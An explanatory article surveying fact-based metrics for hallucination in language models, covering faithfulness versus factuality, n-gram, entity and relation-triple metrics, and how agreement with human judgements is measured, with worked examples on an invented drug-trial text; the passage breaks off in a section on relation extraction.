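# Fact-based metrics for hallucination in language models, and the nuanced errors they miss

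## Faithfulness to a source and the idea of comparing facts

Language models often write from a source, such as a news article to condense, retrieved documents to answer questions from, a letter to translate or a table of results to turn into a match report. The output should stay true to the source, but a fluent output can depart from it without any outward sign. Researchers call such departures hallucinations. Fact-based metrics measure them with a program that extracts facts from the output, checks each one against the source and counts how many the source supports.

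The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time and is still disputed. According to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, the word first had a positive meaning in computer vision, such as filling in the missing parts of an image. Researchers in machine translation then used it for translations that were detached from the source sentence. Ji and colleagues settle on "generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", which they regard as the standard definition. But Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited text-based papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title, and found that only 35 per cent define it as a confident or plausible error. They would keep the word for confident errors and exclude answers in which a model admits doubt.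 Their proposal is designed for questions with one correct answer. When an output has a source, the older meaning still fits, and a hallucination is content that the source contradicts or does not support.

### The source and the world

Much of the confusion comes from not specifying what the output should agree with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

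Faithfulness is an output's agreement with its source, while factuality is its agreement with the world, whatever the source contains. The distinction goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). Some authors write "factual consistency" or even "factuality" when they mean agreement with the source, so a paper's title doesn't reliably show what its metric measures.

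Maynez and colleagues also give an example of a statement that is true but unsupported by its source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but it did not give the year of the election. The journalist's one-sentence summary and one model's summary both gave the year as 2016. The year is correct, so the statement is factual, but it is also unfaithful because a reader could not have learned the year from the article alone.

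A summary can also be false because it is faithful to its source. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an article that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful to the article even though it is false, and correcting the title would make the summary true but unfaithful.

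Estimates of how often unsupported additions are true vary widely. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and the journalist's original, and asked three trained annotators to mark all text that the article did not support. Between 73 and 79 per cent of each system's summaries contained unsupported text. So did 77 per cent of the journalists' summaries, which were the opening sentences of the articles and carried information that the rest did not repeat. Annotators then checked the machine-written summaries that contained hallucinations against Wikipedia and web searches. For the best system, 7.8 per cent of all summaries were unfaithful yet true, roughly a tenth of those with a hallucination. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites a much higher figure for entities (people, places, organisations), more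 than half of which are factual when they appear in summaries without support from the source. Part of the gap probably arises because Maynez and colleagues accepted a summary as factual only if everything in it was true, and a single name is easier to get right than a whole sentence.

Researchers disagree about whether adding true information that isn't in the source is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, and point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Ji and colleagues observe that most researchers are more cautious, because nobody can verify an addition from the source alone. They also observe that tolerance varies with the task. It is low for summaries and reports written from data, and higher for open conversation, where a reply should also be engaging. A doctor reading a summary of a patient's file would presumably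 want no additions, even correct ones.

A practical reason to measure faithfulness separately is that checking it requires only the evidence the model should have used, whereas checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws the same contrast. The source is finite and available, so a patient reader can check whether a summary is faithful by reading both texts.

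### Contradictions and additions

An output can be unfaithful to its source in two ways. It can contradict the source, which is called an intrinsic hallucination, or it can add something that the source neither confirms nor rules out, which is called an extrinsic hallucination. Ji and colleagues illustrate both with an article reporting that American regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that dates the approval to 2021 contradicts the article, while one that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine adds to it, because the article doesn't mention China.

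Additions are often plausible guesses. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model summarizes a news item about a Dr Kim who has published a paper on quantum computing, and writes "Dr. Kim from South Korea". The country is a guess based on the surname, and it might be right.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed meaning since Maynez and colleagues introduced them. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. The Goldsmith article names Sadiq Khan as the likely main rival, but one system called him a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because both the name and the office occur in the article, although the article merely fails to confirm the claim. Under the later definition, a hallucination is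 intrinsic only if it conflicts with the source, regardless of where its words come from. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) measures extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. Figures for "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore count different things.

A metric also needs a rule for claims that the output adds to its source. Liu and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is false according to the chosen authority, and would mark it as unknown if nobody can evaluate it. Maynez and colleagues count any claim that the source article does not support. Their rule is stricter, and it is the natural choice when readers will take the output as a report of its source.

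### Counting shared facts

Li and colleagues sort the automatic measures of faithfulness into families and describe fact-based metrics, which count the overlap of facts between the output and the source, as the most intuitive. Huang and colleagues define these metrics in almost the same way, as measuring the overlap of "pivotal facts". In both surveys, a fact can be an n-gram (a sequence of n consecutive words), an entity (such as a person or a company), or a relation triple, which records a fact as subject, relation and object, as in (maker, raised, price).

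The newer practice of splitting an output into short claims does not fit neatly into this scheme. Huang and colleagues place FActScore, a metric that breaks a text into atomic facts and reports the percentage that a trusted knowledge source supports, under fact-checking for factuality. Qi and colleagues list checking such claims against a source document among methods for faithfulness. Both settings use the same procedure and differ only in the text the claims are compared with, so it makes sense to treat short claims as a fourth form of fact.

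Counting yields two different numbers. Precision is the share of the output's facts that the source supports. Recall is the share of the source's facts that the output contains. An invented source shows how they come apart:

> In an eight-week trial of 212 adults with mild asthma, the drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent. The researchers said it may also help in severe asthma, which they did not test. The maker then raised the price, and two clinics stopped prescribing it.

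Suppose a model condenses this to "The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent in an eight-week trial in Denmark." The output holds three facts: the size of the effect, the length of the trial and the country. The source supports two of them, so precision is 2/3. A reasonable list of the source's own facts has eight entries:

- the trial lasted eight weeks
- it had 212 participants
- they were adults with mild asthma
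- the drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent
- the authors said it may also help in severe asthma
- they did not test that
- the maker raised the price
- two clinics then stopped prescribing the drug

The output covers two of the eight, so recall is 1/4. Many papers combine precision and recall into an F1 score, twice their product divided by their sum, which here is 4/11, or about 0.36. Another reader might list "adults" and "mild asthma" separately and get slightly different figures.

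Precision is the relevant measure of hallucination, since a summary has to leave most things out and low recall is not a fault in itself. But a system can easily get high precision without writing good summaries. Maynez and colleagues point out a similar problem with a related score. A document always fully supports its own first sentence, so a system that copied that sentence every time would get a perfect score.

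Several of the other families rely on entailment. A text entails a statement if a reader who accepts the text would also have to accept the statement. The asthma source entails "More than 200 people took part in the trial", although it contains no such sentence. Classifiers trained to detect entailment take the source as premise and the output as hypothesis, and label the pair entailed, contradicted or neutral. The contradicted and neutral labels correspond to the contradictions and additions described above.

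- **Entailment classifiers** estimate how likely it is that the source entails the output, either as a whole or sentence by sentence.
- **Question-answering metrics** generate questions from the output, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match.
- **Uncertainty-based metrics** use the probabilities that a model assigned to its own words, on the assumption that low confidence goes with hallucination.
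- **Language-model judges** receive the source, the output and a set of instructions, and return a yes-or-no verdict or a grade.

These families overlap. PARENT, a metric for text written from tables, counts n-grams and uses an entailment model to decide whether the table supports each one, yet Li and colleagues classify it as fact-based. A metric that splits an output into short claims also needs a verifier to check each claim, often an entailment classifier or a language model. A metric is fact-based if it first divides the output into facts and then adds up the results for each fact.

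Huang and colleagues write in their survey that n-gram metrics typically fail to pick up "nuanced discrepancies" between output and source. They present entity-based metrics as an improvement but add that the relations between correctly matched entities can still be wrong. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) write more broadly that automatic metrics, including fact-based ones, "may miss nuanced errors".

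### Six ways to get the source wrong

The asthma text is short enough to show what such errors look like. Each rendering below misreports it in a different way.

| Error | Faulty rendering | What the source contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | The drug cut night-time attacks by 40 per cent. | A cut of 30 per cent |
| Swapped roles | The clinics raised the price. | The maker raised the price |
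| Dropped hedge | The drug also helps in severe asthma. | The authors said it "may also help" |
| Widened scope | The drug cuts night-time attacks in people with asthma. | A result for adults with mild asthma |
| Reversed order | Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug, and the maker raised the price. | The price rise came first |
| Misleading omission | The authors said the drug may also help in severe asthma. | The same statement, followed by "which they did not test" |

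The wrong number and the swapped roles are ordinary contradictions, which anyone who compares the two texts will see. The swapped roles also show that an error need not introduce new material, since the clinics and the price increase are both in the source.

Dropping the hedge turns a possibility into a finding. This makes the rendering an addition to the source, even though it adds no name, number or event. It does not contradict the source, since the drug may well help in severe asthma. Liu and colleagues insist that any method that extracts claims should keep "X is true" and "X is likely true" separate, because they are different claims. Widening the scope is also a subtle addition, because "people with asthma" includes children and severe cases, and the trial included neither.

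Reversing the order makes no logical difference, because "A and B" is true whenever "B and A" is, but readers assume that events happened in the order they are told. A reader of this version could easily conclude that the maker raised the price to make up for lost sales. The source puts the price rise first, which suggests that it drove the clinics away.

The misleading omission is the hardest of the six to classify. The source entails the whole sentence, including its hedge. But the sentence omits that the trial offers no evidence on severe asthma, and without that fact readers can mistake the authors' remark for a cautious reading of their data. Maynez and colleagues count a hallucination only where the source does not support a stretch of text, so by their definition the sentence contains none. It is unfaithful only if faithfulness also covers the impression that a text leaves.

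## How a metric's agreement with people is measured

To find out whether a metric detects errors such as a dropped hedge or a reversed order, researchers compare its scores with human judgments. Annotators read a set of outputs beside their sources and label each one, the metric scores the same outputs, and researchers calculate how closely the scores and labels agree. The result depends on the metric and also, often heavily, on which outputs are tested.

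The labels come in several forms. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) asked three annotators to judge each sentence of a summary and averaged the judgements into a score between 0 and 1. The annotators of SummEval, another collection of news summaries, rated consistency with the article from 1 to 5. *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark that combines 11 datasets, reduces every label to yes or no. It counts a SummEval summary as faithful only if every expert gave it a 5, so a summary with one small error gets the same label as one that is entirely invented. *SummaC* (2021) applies a similar rule to SummEval but counts 91 per cent of the summaries as faithful, compared with 82 per cent in *TRUE*. Annotators also disagree with one another, which limits how well any metric can agree with them.

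### Correlation, AUC and balanced accuracy

Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line when the metric's scores are plotted against the human labels. For each output, the calculation multiplies the score's difference from the average score by the label's difference from the average label. It then divides the mean of these products by the standard deviation of the scores and by that of the labels. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

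Spearman correlation applies the Pearson formula to ranks. Suppose people rate three outputs 1, 2 and 3, and a metric scores the same outputs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.92 because the metric's scores, unlike the ratings, are unevenly spaced.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faithful output scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 50 per cent, and perfect separation gives 100 per cent. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms at every possible threshold, so researchers don't have to choose one. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark of paired summaries, uses AUC for this reason.

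Filtering out bad summaries requires a threshold, and *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) warns that a good AUC does not guarantee good decisions. For example, a metric might give faithful news summaries 0.9 and unfaithful ones 0.8, but give faithful chat replies 0.5 and unfaithful ones 0.4. Its AUC would be 100 per cent on each kind of text, but a threshold of 0.85, which separates the news summaries perfectly, would reject every chat reply.

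Balanced accuracy measures decisions after the threshold is in place. It is the average of two shares:

> balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of unfaithful outputs that the metric flags + share of faithful outputs that it passes)

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead when one class is rare. Across the six datasets of *SummaC*, the share of faithful summaries ranges from 7 to 91 per cent. A metric that labelled every SummEval summary faithful would be right 91 per cent of the time without detecting any errors, but its balanced accuracy would be 50 per cent. On these datasets, a simple check for names that don't occur in the article had an average balanced accuracy of 56.8 per cent, and the best method of 2021 averaged 74.4 per cent.

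Two metrics can have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite errors, which matters for uses such as screening medical summaries. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared two verifiers on answers to experts' questions. GPT-4-turbo passed 68 per cent of the supported claims and caught 53 per cent of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a smaller specialised model, had nearly the reverse rates.

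*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) points out that developers have validated their metrics on different tasks, with different statistics and with human labels of uneven quality. A correlation of 0.5 in one paper is therefore not necessarily better than 0.4 in another.

### Whole systems and single outputs

Researchers often use a metric to compare the faithfulness of several models, and they test it for this purpose with system-level correlation. They average the metric's scores and the human labels for each model, then correlate the two sets of averages. The correlation can be high even when the metric judges single outputs poorly, because random errors cancel out in an average.

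*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula relating the share of outputs a metric flags to a system's true error rate. If the metric flags a fixed share of unfaithful outputs and a smaller fixed share of faithful ones, the overall share it flags rises linearly with the error rate. The slope is the difference between the two fixed shares.

A metric can rank systems correctly even when it judges single outputs poorly. For example, a weak metric that flags 60 per cent of unfaithful outputs and 40 per cent of faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent. If three systems are unfaithful in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of their outputs, the metric flags 44, 48 and 52 per cent of their outputs. With 5,000 outputs from each system, chance typically moves the gap between neighbouring systems by only about one percentage point, so the metric will nearly always rank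 them correctly. The system-level correlation is close to 1, while the correlation over the 15,000 single outputs is only about 0.2.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on both single contests and the ranking of systems using the same data, though they studied which chatbot answers people prefer, not faithfulness. Users had already voted on 4,000 contests between nine systems, and five language-model judges decided the same contests. For single contests, the paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached a kappa of only 0.30, yet it put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the human votes. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and matched the human order on only 21 pairs, so averaging over many contests doesn't make every judge's ranking agree well with people's.

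Averaging over more outputs does not correct a metric's mistakes when they are not random. If one system's errors are mostly nuanced and another's are mostly invented names, a metric that detects only invented names will overrate the first system. Godbole and Jia found a similar bias in GPT-4-turbo, which overestimated the room for improvement on one set of news summaries by 7.3 percentage points for small models and 0.8 for large ones.

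Measured agreement also depends on which systems are compared. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that a metric's score for agreement rises when it ranks a very bad system below a very good one, although researchers mostly compare systems of similar quality. They compared human ratings of relevance and content with ROUGE, which counts the n-grams that a summary shares with a human-written one. Papers typically reported an improvement of about half a ROUGE point, but among pairs of systems less than half a point apart, ROUGE's ranking had almost no correlation with the human one.

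A correlation is also unstable when it is computed over only a few systems. None of the 11 datasets that Godbole and Jia examined had outputs from more than six systems, which they consider too few for a reliable correlation.

Metrics sometimes agree with people better on single outputs than over whole systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) computed a correlation for each article, across the summaries that different systems wrote of it, and averaged the results. For systems that copy sentences from the article, most metrics agreed better with people at this level than at the system level. The annotators checked whether a summary covered the important content, so the result may not carry over to faithfulness. But agreement at one level cannot substitute for agreement at the other, and *TRUE* argues that a system-level correlation is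 of little use to someone who must accept or reject a particular text.

### Correlation that comes from mixing datasets

Pooling outputs from different datasets can make a metric correlate with human judgments even when it cannot detect errors. FRANK combines summaries from XSum, which has one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, and CNN/DM, which has longer summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Pagnoni and colleagues found errors in 92 per cent of the machine-written summaries for XSum and 43 per cent of those for CNN/DM.

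A hypothetical metric gives every XSum summary 0 and every CNN/DM summary 1. In a pool of 100 summaries from each dataset, 8 of the XSum summaries and 57 of the CNN/DM summaries are faithful. The metric's correlation with the human labels is 0.52, although it gives faithful and unfaithful XSum summaries the same score.

Partial correlation removes this effect. It groups summaries by system and dataset, then subtracts the group's average metric score from each metric score. It does the same with the human labels and correlates what remains. The imaginary metric gives every summary in a group the same score, so all its scores become zero after the subtraction.

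The problem also occurs with real metrics. When Pagnoni and colleagues plotted the scores of FEQA, a question-answering metric, against human judgements, the line through all the data rose clearly, but the lines within each group were almost flat. FEQA's partial correlation was 0.00. The highest partial Pearson correlation of any metric they tested was 0.27.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Judges?* (Fu, Laskar and colleagues, 2023) applied the same correction to language models that rated summaries directly, and GPT-4's corrected correlation was only 0.09. Earlier work found higher ordinary correlations, but on other datasets, so the correction may explain only part of the gap.

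Partial correlation is the right statistic for judging outputs within a group, but it understates how useful a metric is for ranking systems. If one system really is less faithful than another and the metric gives it lower scores, partial correlation removes this genuine agreement along with the spurious agreement.

### When the mix of errors changes

Even within one dataset and one system, a single agreement score can hide what a metric misses. Suppose annotators label 100 summaries and find an invented name in 40, only a nuanced error in 10, and nothing wrong in 50. A metric flags every invented name and nothing else.

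When scores and labels are both yes or no, the Pearson correlation depends on four counts: hits (unfaithful summaries that were flagged), misses (unfaithful but not flagged), false alarms (faithful but flagged) and correct passes (faithful and not flagged). The numerator is hits times correct passes, minus misses times false alarms. The denominator is the square root of the product of the numbers of unfaithful, faithful, flagged and unflagged summaries.

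Better models then reduce the invented names to 2. The 10 nuanced errors remain, the other 88 summaries are clean, and the metric itself is unchanged.

| | Original models | Better models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names (hits) | 40 | 2 |
| Nuanced errors only (misses) | 10 | 10 |
| Clean but flagged (false alarms) | 0 | 0 |
| Clean and not flagged (correct passes) | 50 | 88 |
| Correlation | (40 × 50 − 10 × 0) / √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60) = 0.82 | (2 × 88 − 10 × 0) / √(12 × 88 × 2 × 98) = 0.39 |
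| Balanced accuracy | ½ × (40/50 + 50/50) = 90 per cent | ½ × (2/12 + 88/88) = 58 per cent |

The metric finds none of the nuanced errors in either set, even though a correlation of 0.82 and a balanced accuracy of 90 per cent would look excellent in a paper. AUC doesn't reveal this either. For a metric with only yes-or-no outputs, AUC equals balanced accuracy, so it also falls from 90 to 58 per cent. Plain accuracy stays at 90 per cent because the metric makes the same ten mistakes in both sets.

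The metric does worse because nuanced errors have grown from a fifth of the unfaithful summaries to five sixths, not because errors have become rarer. Collot and colleagues favour balanced accuracy because it does not depend on how common errors are. If both kinds of error had become rarer in the same proportion, leaving 8 invented names, 2 nuanced errors and 90 clean summaries, balanced accuracy would still be 90 per cent and the correlation would rise to 0.88.

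A high figure doesn't show that a metric misses nuanced errors, either. A different metric might find 32 of the 40 invented names and 8 of the 10 nuanced errors in the original set, with no false alarms. It would also have 40 hits and 10 misses, so its correlation and balanced accuracy would be the same as the first metric's. A third metric that flagged only the nuanced errors would have a correlation of 0.33 on the original set and 0.90 on the later one. Correlation depends on both the metric and the mix of errors in the set, so one figure can't show whether the metric detects nuanced errors.

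There is evidence that real metrics depend on the mix in this way. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called an example easy if the classifier was confidently right, and hard if it was wrong without being especially unsure. All six metrics they tested had a lower AUC on the hard examples than on the easy ones. Examples with misleading surface features are not quite the same as nuanced errors, but these metrics would score higher on a benchmark full of easy examples.

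### Testing one kind of error at a time

One remedy is to break the agreement down by type of error. Pagnoni and colleagues recomputed the partial correlation after leaving out one type of error, and took a large drop as a sign that the metric detects that type. In the hypothetical example, leaving out the 40 invented names from the original set would eliminate the correlation, while leaving out the 10 nuanced errors would raise it to 1.

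Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, ran a similar test on three metrics, but flipped the labels of each error type instead of dropping the cases. The metrics generally did worst on errors in how statements refer or connect to one another. Such a breakdown needs enough cases of each type, but wrong links between statements, including wrong order, made up only about 3 per cent of the errors in FRANK.

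Researchers can also test a metric on errors they insert themselves. *BUMP* pairs each faithful summary with a copy that contains a single error, and counts how often a metric gives the faulty copy the lower score. Metrics rank differently on this count than on AUC, which makes sense because a metric can score every faulty copy lower and still have a poor AUC if its scores vary widely from one article to the next.

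In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five versions of each correct answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with many errors, and tested whether a metric's score fell as the errors increased. In an answer about American independence, the first error moves the declaration from 4 July to 5 August, and in the last version the colonies escape Spanish rule instead of British rule. The metric compares each version with a reference answer rather than a source, but the method would work with either.

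Inserting errors deliberately lets the experimenter control the mix of errors, but makes the test somewhat less realistic. According to Gharsallah and colleagues, *BUMP* used errors written by people because those written by models were systematically different. Changes to dates, names and quantities are also the easiest errors to produce, and a metric can pass a test made of these without being tested on misleading omissions.

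## Facts as words, names and relation triples

The earliest fact-based metrics used fairly simple programs to extract word sequences, names or relation triples from a text. Of these, triples have the most structure and word sequences the least. More structure exposes more kinds of error but makes facts harder to extract and match.

### Word sequences

The best-known n-gram metric is ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. It compares a summary with a reference, a text that a person wrote as an example of good output. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between.

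For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, the calculation runs over every distinct n-gram in the output:

> overlap = Σ min(times the n-gram occurs in the output, times it occurs in the reference)
>
> precision = overlap ÷ number of n-grams in the output
>
> recall = overlap ÷ number of n-grams in the reference

Taking the smaller count stops an output from gaining credit by repeating a word. Similarity to a reference is not faithfulness, but the same formula measures agreement with a source if the source takes the reference's place. Here is the precision of three faulty outputs and one faithful one against the asthma source:

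| Output | Words found in the source | Word pairs found in the source |
|---|---|---|
| The drug cut night-time attacks by 40 per cent. (wrong number) | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| The clinics raised the price. (swapped roles) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| The drug also helps in severe asthma. (dropped hedge) | 6 of 7 | 3 of 6 |
| The manufacturer now charges more. (faithful) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |

The faithful sentence scores far below the other three because it shares only the word "the" with the source. The sentence with swapped roles gets full marks when single words are counted. Counting pairs of words halves its score, but this is partly accidental, because one of the missing pairs is "the clinics" where the source has "two clinics". The sentence without the hedge loses points for the final "s" in "helps" but none for leaving out "may". A version of ROUGE that reduces words to their stems would find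 all seven of that sentence's words in the source.

Knowledge F1 applies the same idea to conversation. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) uses datasets in which a human speaker consulted a passage before replying. Ordinary F1 compares the individual words of the model's reply with those of the human's reply, while Knowledge F1 compares them with the passage. Models that looked up documents beat models that did not on both scores, but by a wider margin on Knowledge F1. This suggests they were using the relevant knowledge and not just sounding more like the human speaker.

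Knowledge F1 also penalises short replies because it includes recall. If the passage is the 19-word first sentence of the asthma source, the accurate reply "The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent" scores 0.64, and the same reply with "40" instead of "30" scores 0.57. The shorter reply "The drug cut night-time attacks" contains no error but scores 0.42.

Text written from a table has to be scored differently, because a table has few of the words that a sentence needs. PARENT, the n-gram metric for such text, was designed to handle references that contain facts missing from the table. Li and colleagues explain that its precision gives credit for an n-gram if either the table or the reference supports it. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) tested PARENT on biographies written from Wikipedia tables. Across different systems, its correlation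 with human judgements was 0.91, against 0.52 for ROUGE. Across versions of one system with different settings, the correlation was 0.76 for PARENT and −0.59 for ROUGE, so ROUGE tended to give higher scores to the versions that people liked less.

Giving credit for the reference makes PARENT unsuitable as a strict measure of faithfulness. A model can repeat an unsupported fact that also happens to be in the reference and lose nothing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints*, therefore removed the reference from the calculation and called the result PARENT-T:

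> precision = Σ (share of the n-gram's words that occur in the table × times the n-gram occurs in the output) ÷ number of n-grams in the output

One of their tables describes Willie Burden, a football player who was born in Raleigh, studied at Ohio University and died in Atlanta. The word pair "Ohio University" counts as 1 and "to Ohio" as ½. But the true sentence "He was born in Raleigh" and the false sentence "He was born in Atlanta" get the same score, since both cities are in the table. PARENT-T precision is also not the share of an output's facts that are true, because words such as "was" and "born" count against every sentence that uses them. This is partly why the best system that Wang and colleagues tested scored only 43.5 per cent.

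### ROUGE as a source of labels

Researchers also use ROUGE to decide which answers count as hallucinations when they test a detector. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 score against a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) examined this rule on three sets of factual questions. It replaced the ROUGE labels with labels from the language model GPT-4o-mini, which received the question, the reference answer and the answer under test.

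Two of their examples show how the rule fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a full sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. The reference answer is just "1813", so the sentence has an F1 score of about 0.15 and the rule labels it a hallucination. Asked how many episodes a television season had, a model answered "23 episodes", but the reference answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the F1 score is 0.5 and the rule accepts the answer.

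Such labels can make a detector look much better than it is. One detector in the study uses perplexity, a measure of how low a probability a model gave its own words, as a sign of hallucination. For answers by Mistral 7B to one set of questions, its AUC was 85.2 per cent with ROUGE labels and 58.4 per cent with the judge's labels. Janiak and colleagues report this as a drop of 45.9 per cent, but they divide the difference by the lower score. Divided by the higher score, the drop is 31 per cent. This is an extreme case, and for Llama 3.1 8B on another set of questions, the same detector's AUC rose from 73.3 per cent with ROUGE labels to 78.9 per cent with the judge's labels.

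Answer length explains much of the inflation. On the questions where perplexity's score fell most, a detector that treats longer answers as more likely to be hallucinations had an AUC of 93.4 per cent with ROUGE labels, higher than any of the more elaborate detectors. With the judge's labels, its AUC was 63.4 per cent.

Janiak and colleagues also asked people to label 200 answers, including many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. People confirmed 40 per cent of ROUGE's hallucination labels and 74 per cent of the judge's. ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample, where disagreements are less common.

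All of these labels come from comparing an answer with a reference answer, not with a source. The problem with length comes mostly from the short references, and it should be smaller when a metric measures precision against a whole article. But a long source would not solve the problem with "23 episodes", because a wrong number would still count as only one wrong word.

### Names

Counting names puts more weight on the words that matter most. According to *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), the errors of summarization models at the time most often involved names, numbers and pronouns. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, proposed a simple check for invented names:

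> entity precision = number of named entities in the output that also occur in the source ÷ number of named entities in the output

An off-the-shelf program finds the names. In one example, a model wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands are likely to drink fewer cups of coffee than those in the UK. Of the three countries, only the UK is missing from the article, so entity precision is 2/3. N-gram precision would count the UK as just one unsupported word out of 23.

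ROUGE barely reflects invented names, as an experiment by Nan and colleagues shows. They removed training examples whose reference summaries contained names missing from the article. After training on the remaining examples, the model's entity precision on summaries of BBC articles rose from 93.6 to 98.2 per cent, while its ROUGE-1 score fell from 45.6 to 45.4.

The matching rule is lenient, because articles and summaries often use different forms of a name. A name counts as found if any part of it, apart from words such as "the", occurs in the source. "Obama" in an article supports "Barack Obama" in a summary, but it would also support "Michelle Obama", even if the article never mentions her.

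Nan and colleagues ignore dates, times and numerals because people write them in too many ways. The asthma source and its faulty versions contain no names at all, so their entity precision is zero divided by zero. A looser version of the metric could count any noun phrase or number, and require numbers to match exactly:

- **Wrong number:** the output contains the drug, night-time attacks and 40 per cent, and the source contains two of the three.
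- **Swapped roles:** the output contains the clinics and the price, and the source contains both.
- **Dropped hedge:** the output contains the drug and severe asthma, and the source contains both.

The wrong number now lowers the score by a third, up from a ninth. The swapped roles and the dropped hedge don't lower it at all, because a list of names leaves out the claims made about them.

Ji and colleagues describe a similar measure for text written from tables, the share of entities in the text that match nothing in the table. It has the same limitation. If the text swaps a player's birthplace and place of death, the score stays the same because both places are in the table.

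This limitation had a limited effect when Nan and colleagues wrote. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports labels for 2,838 entities in machine-written summaries. Annotators marked 862 as additions, of which 441 were true and 421 false, and only 55 as intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source. Entity precision penalises additions whether or not they are true, as a measure of faithfulness should, but it usually counts a misused name as correct. Intrinsic hallucinations made up only 6 per cent of the hallucinated entities, but their share would grow if models stopped adding names and still confused those in the source.

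### Relation triples

A triple records how two things are related, so it can distinguish a maker that raised a price from a clinic that did. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*, used triples to evaluate a model that wrote the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They compared its text with the real opening section, so their "factual accuracy" measures agreement with a reference and not with the model's source. The calculation has three steps, which would work equally well with a source:

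1. Extract the triples from both texts.
2. Keep an output triple only if the reference has a triple with the same subject and relation.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining output triples that also have the same object as in the reference.

For example, the reference might be "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the output "Brad Pitt was born in 1961". The triples are (Brad Pitt, born in, 1963) and (Brad Pitt, born in, 1961). The subject and relation match but the object does not, so factual accuracy is 0. ROUGE-1 would be 0.83, because five of the six words are the same.

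The filter in step 2 discards claims that the reference neither confirms nor refutes. Goodrich and colleagues added it because their metric has no outside source to check them against. The metric therefore penalises claims that contradict the reference, but a model could invent any number of facts that the reference doesn't address without lowering its score.

#### From free-form extraction to a fixed list

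Open information extraction (OpenIE), the older way to extract triples, takes the relation directly from the words that link two phrases in a sentence. It extracts (Person, born in, town) from "Person was born in that town" and (town, is the birthplace of, Person) from "That town is the birthplace of Person". The sentences state the same fact, but their triples differ in every position.

Free-form extraction also yields many useless triples. Goodrich and colleagues ran an OpenIE program on a biography of the actor Christopher Simon, who produced the film *Miss You Already*. One of the triples was (You, Already directed by, Catherine Hardwicke).

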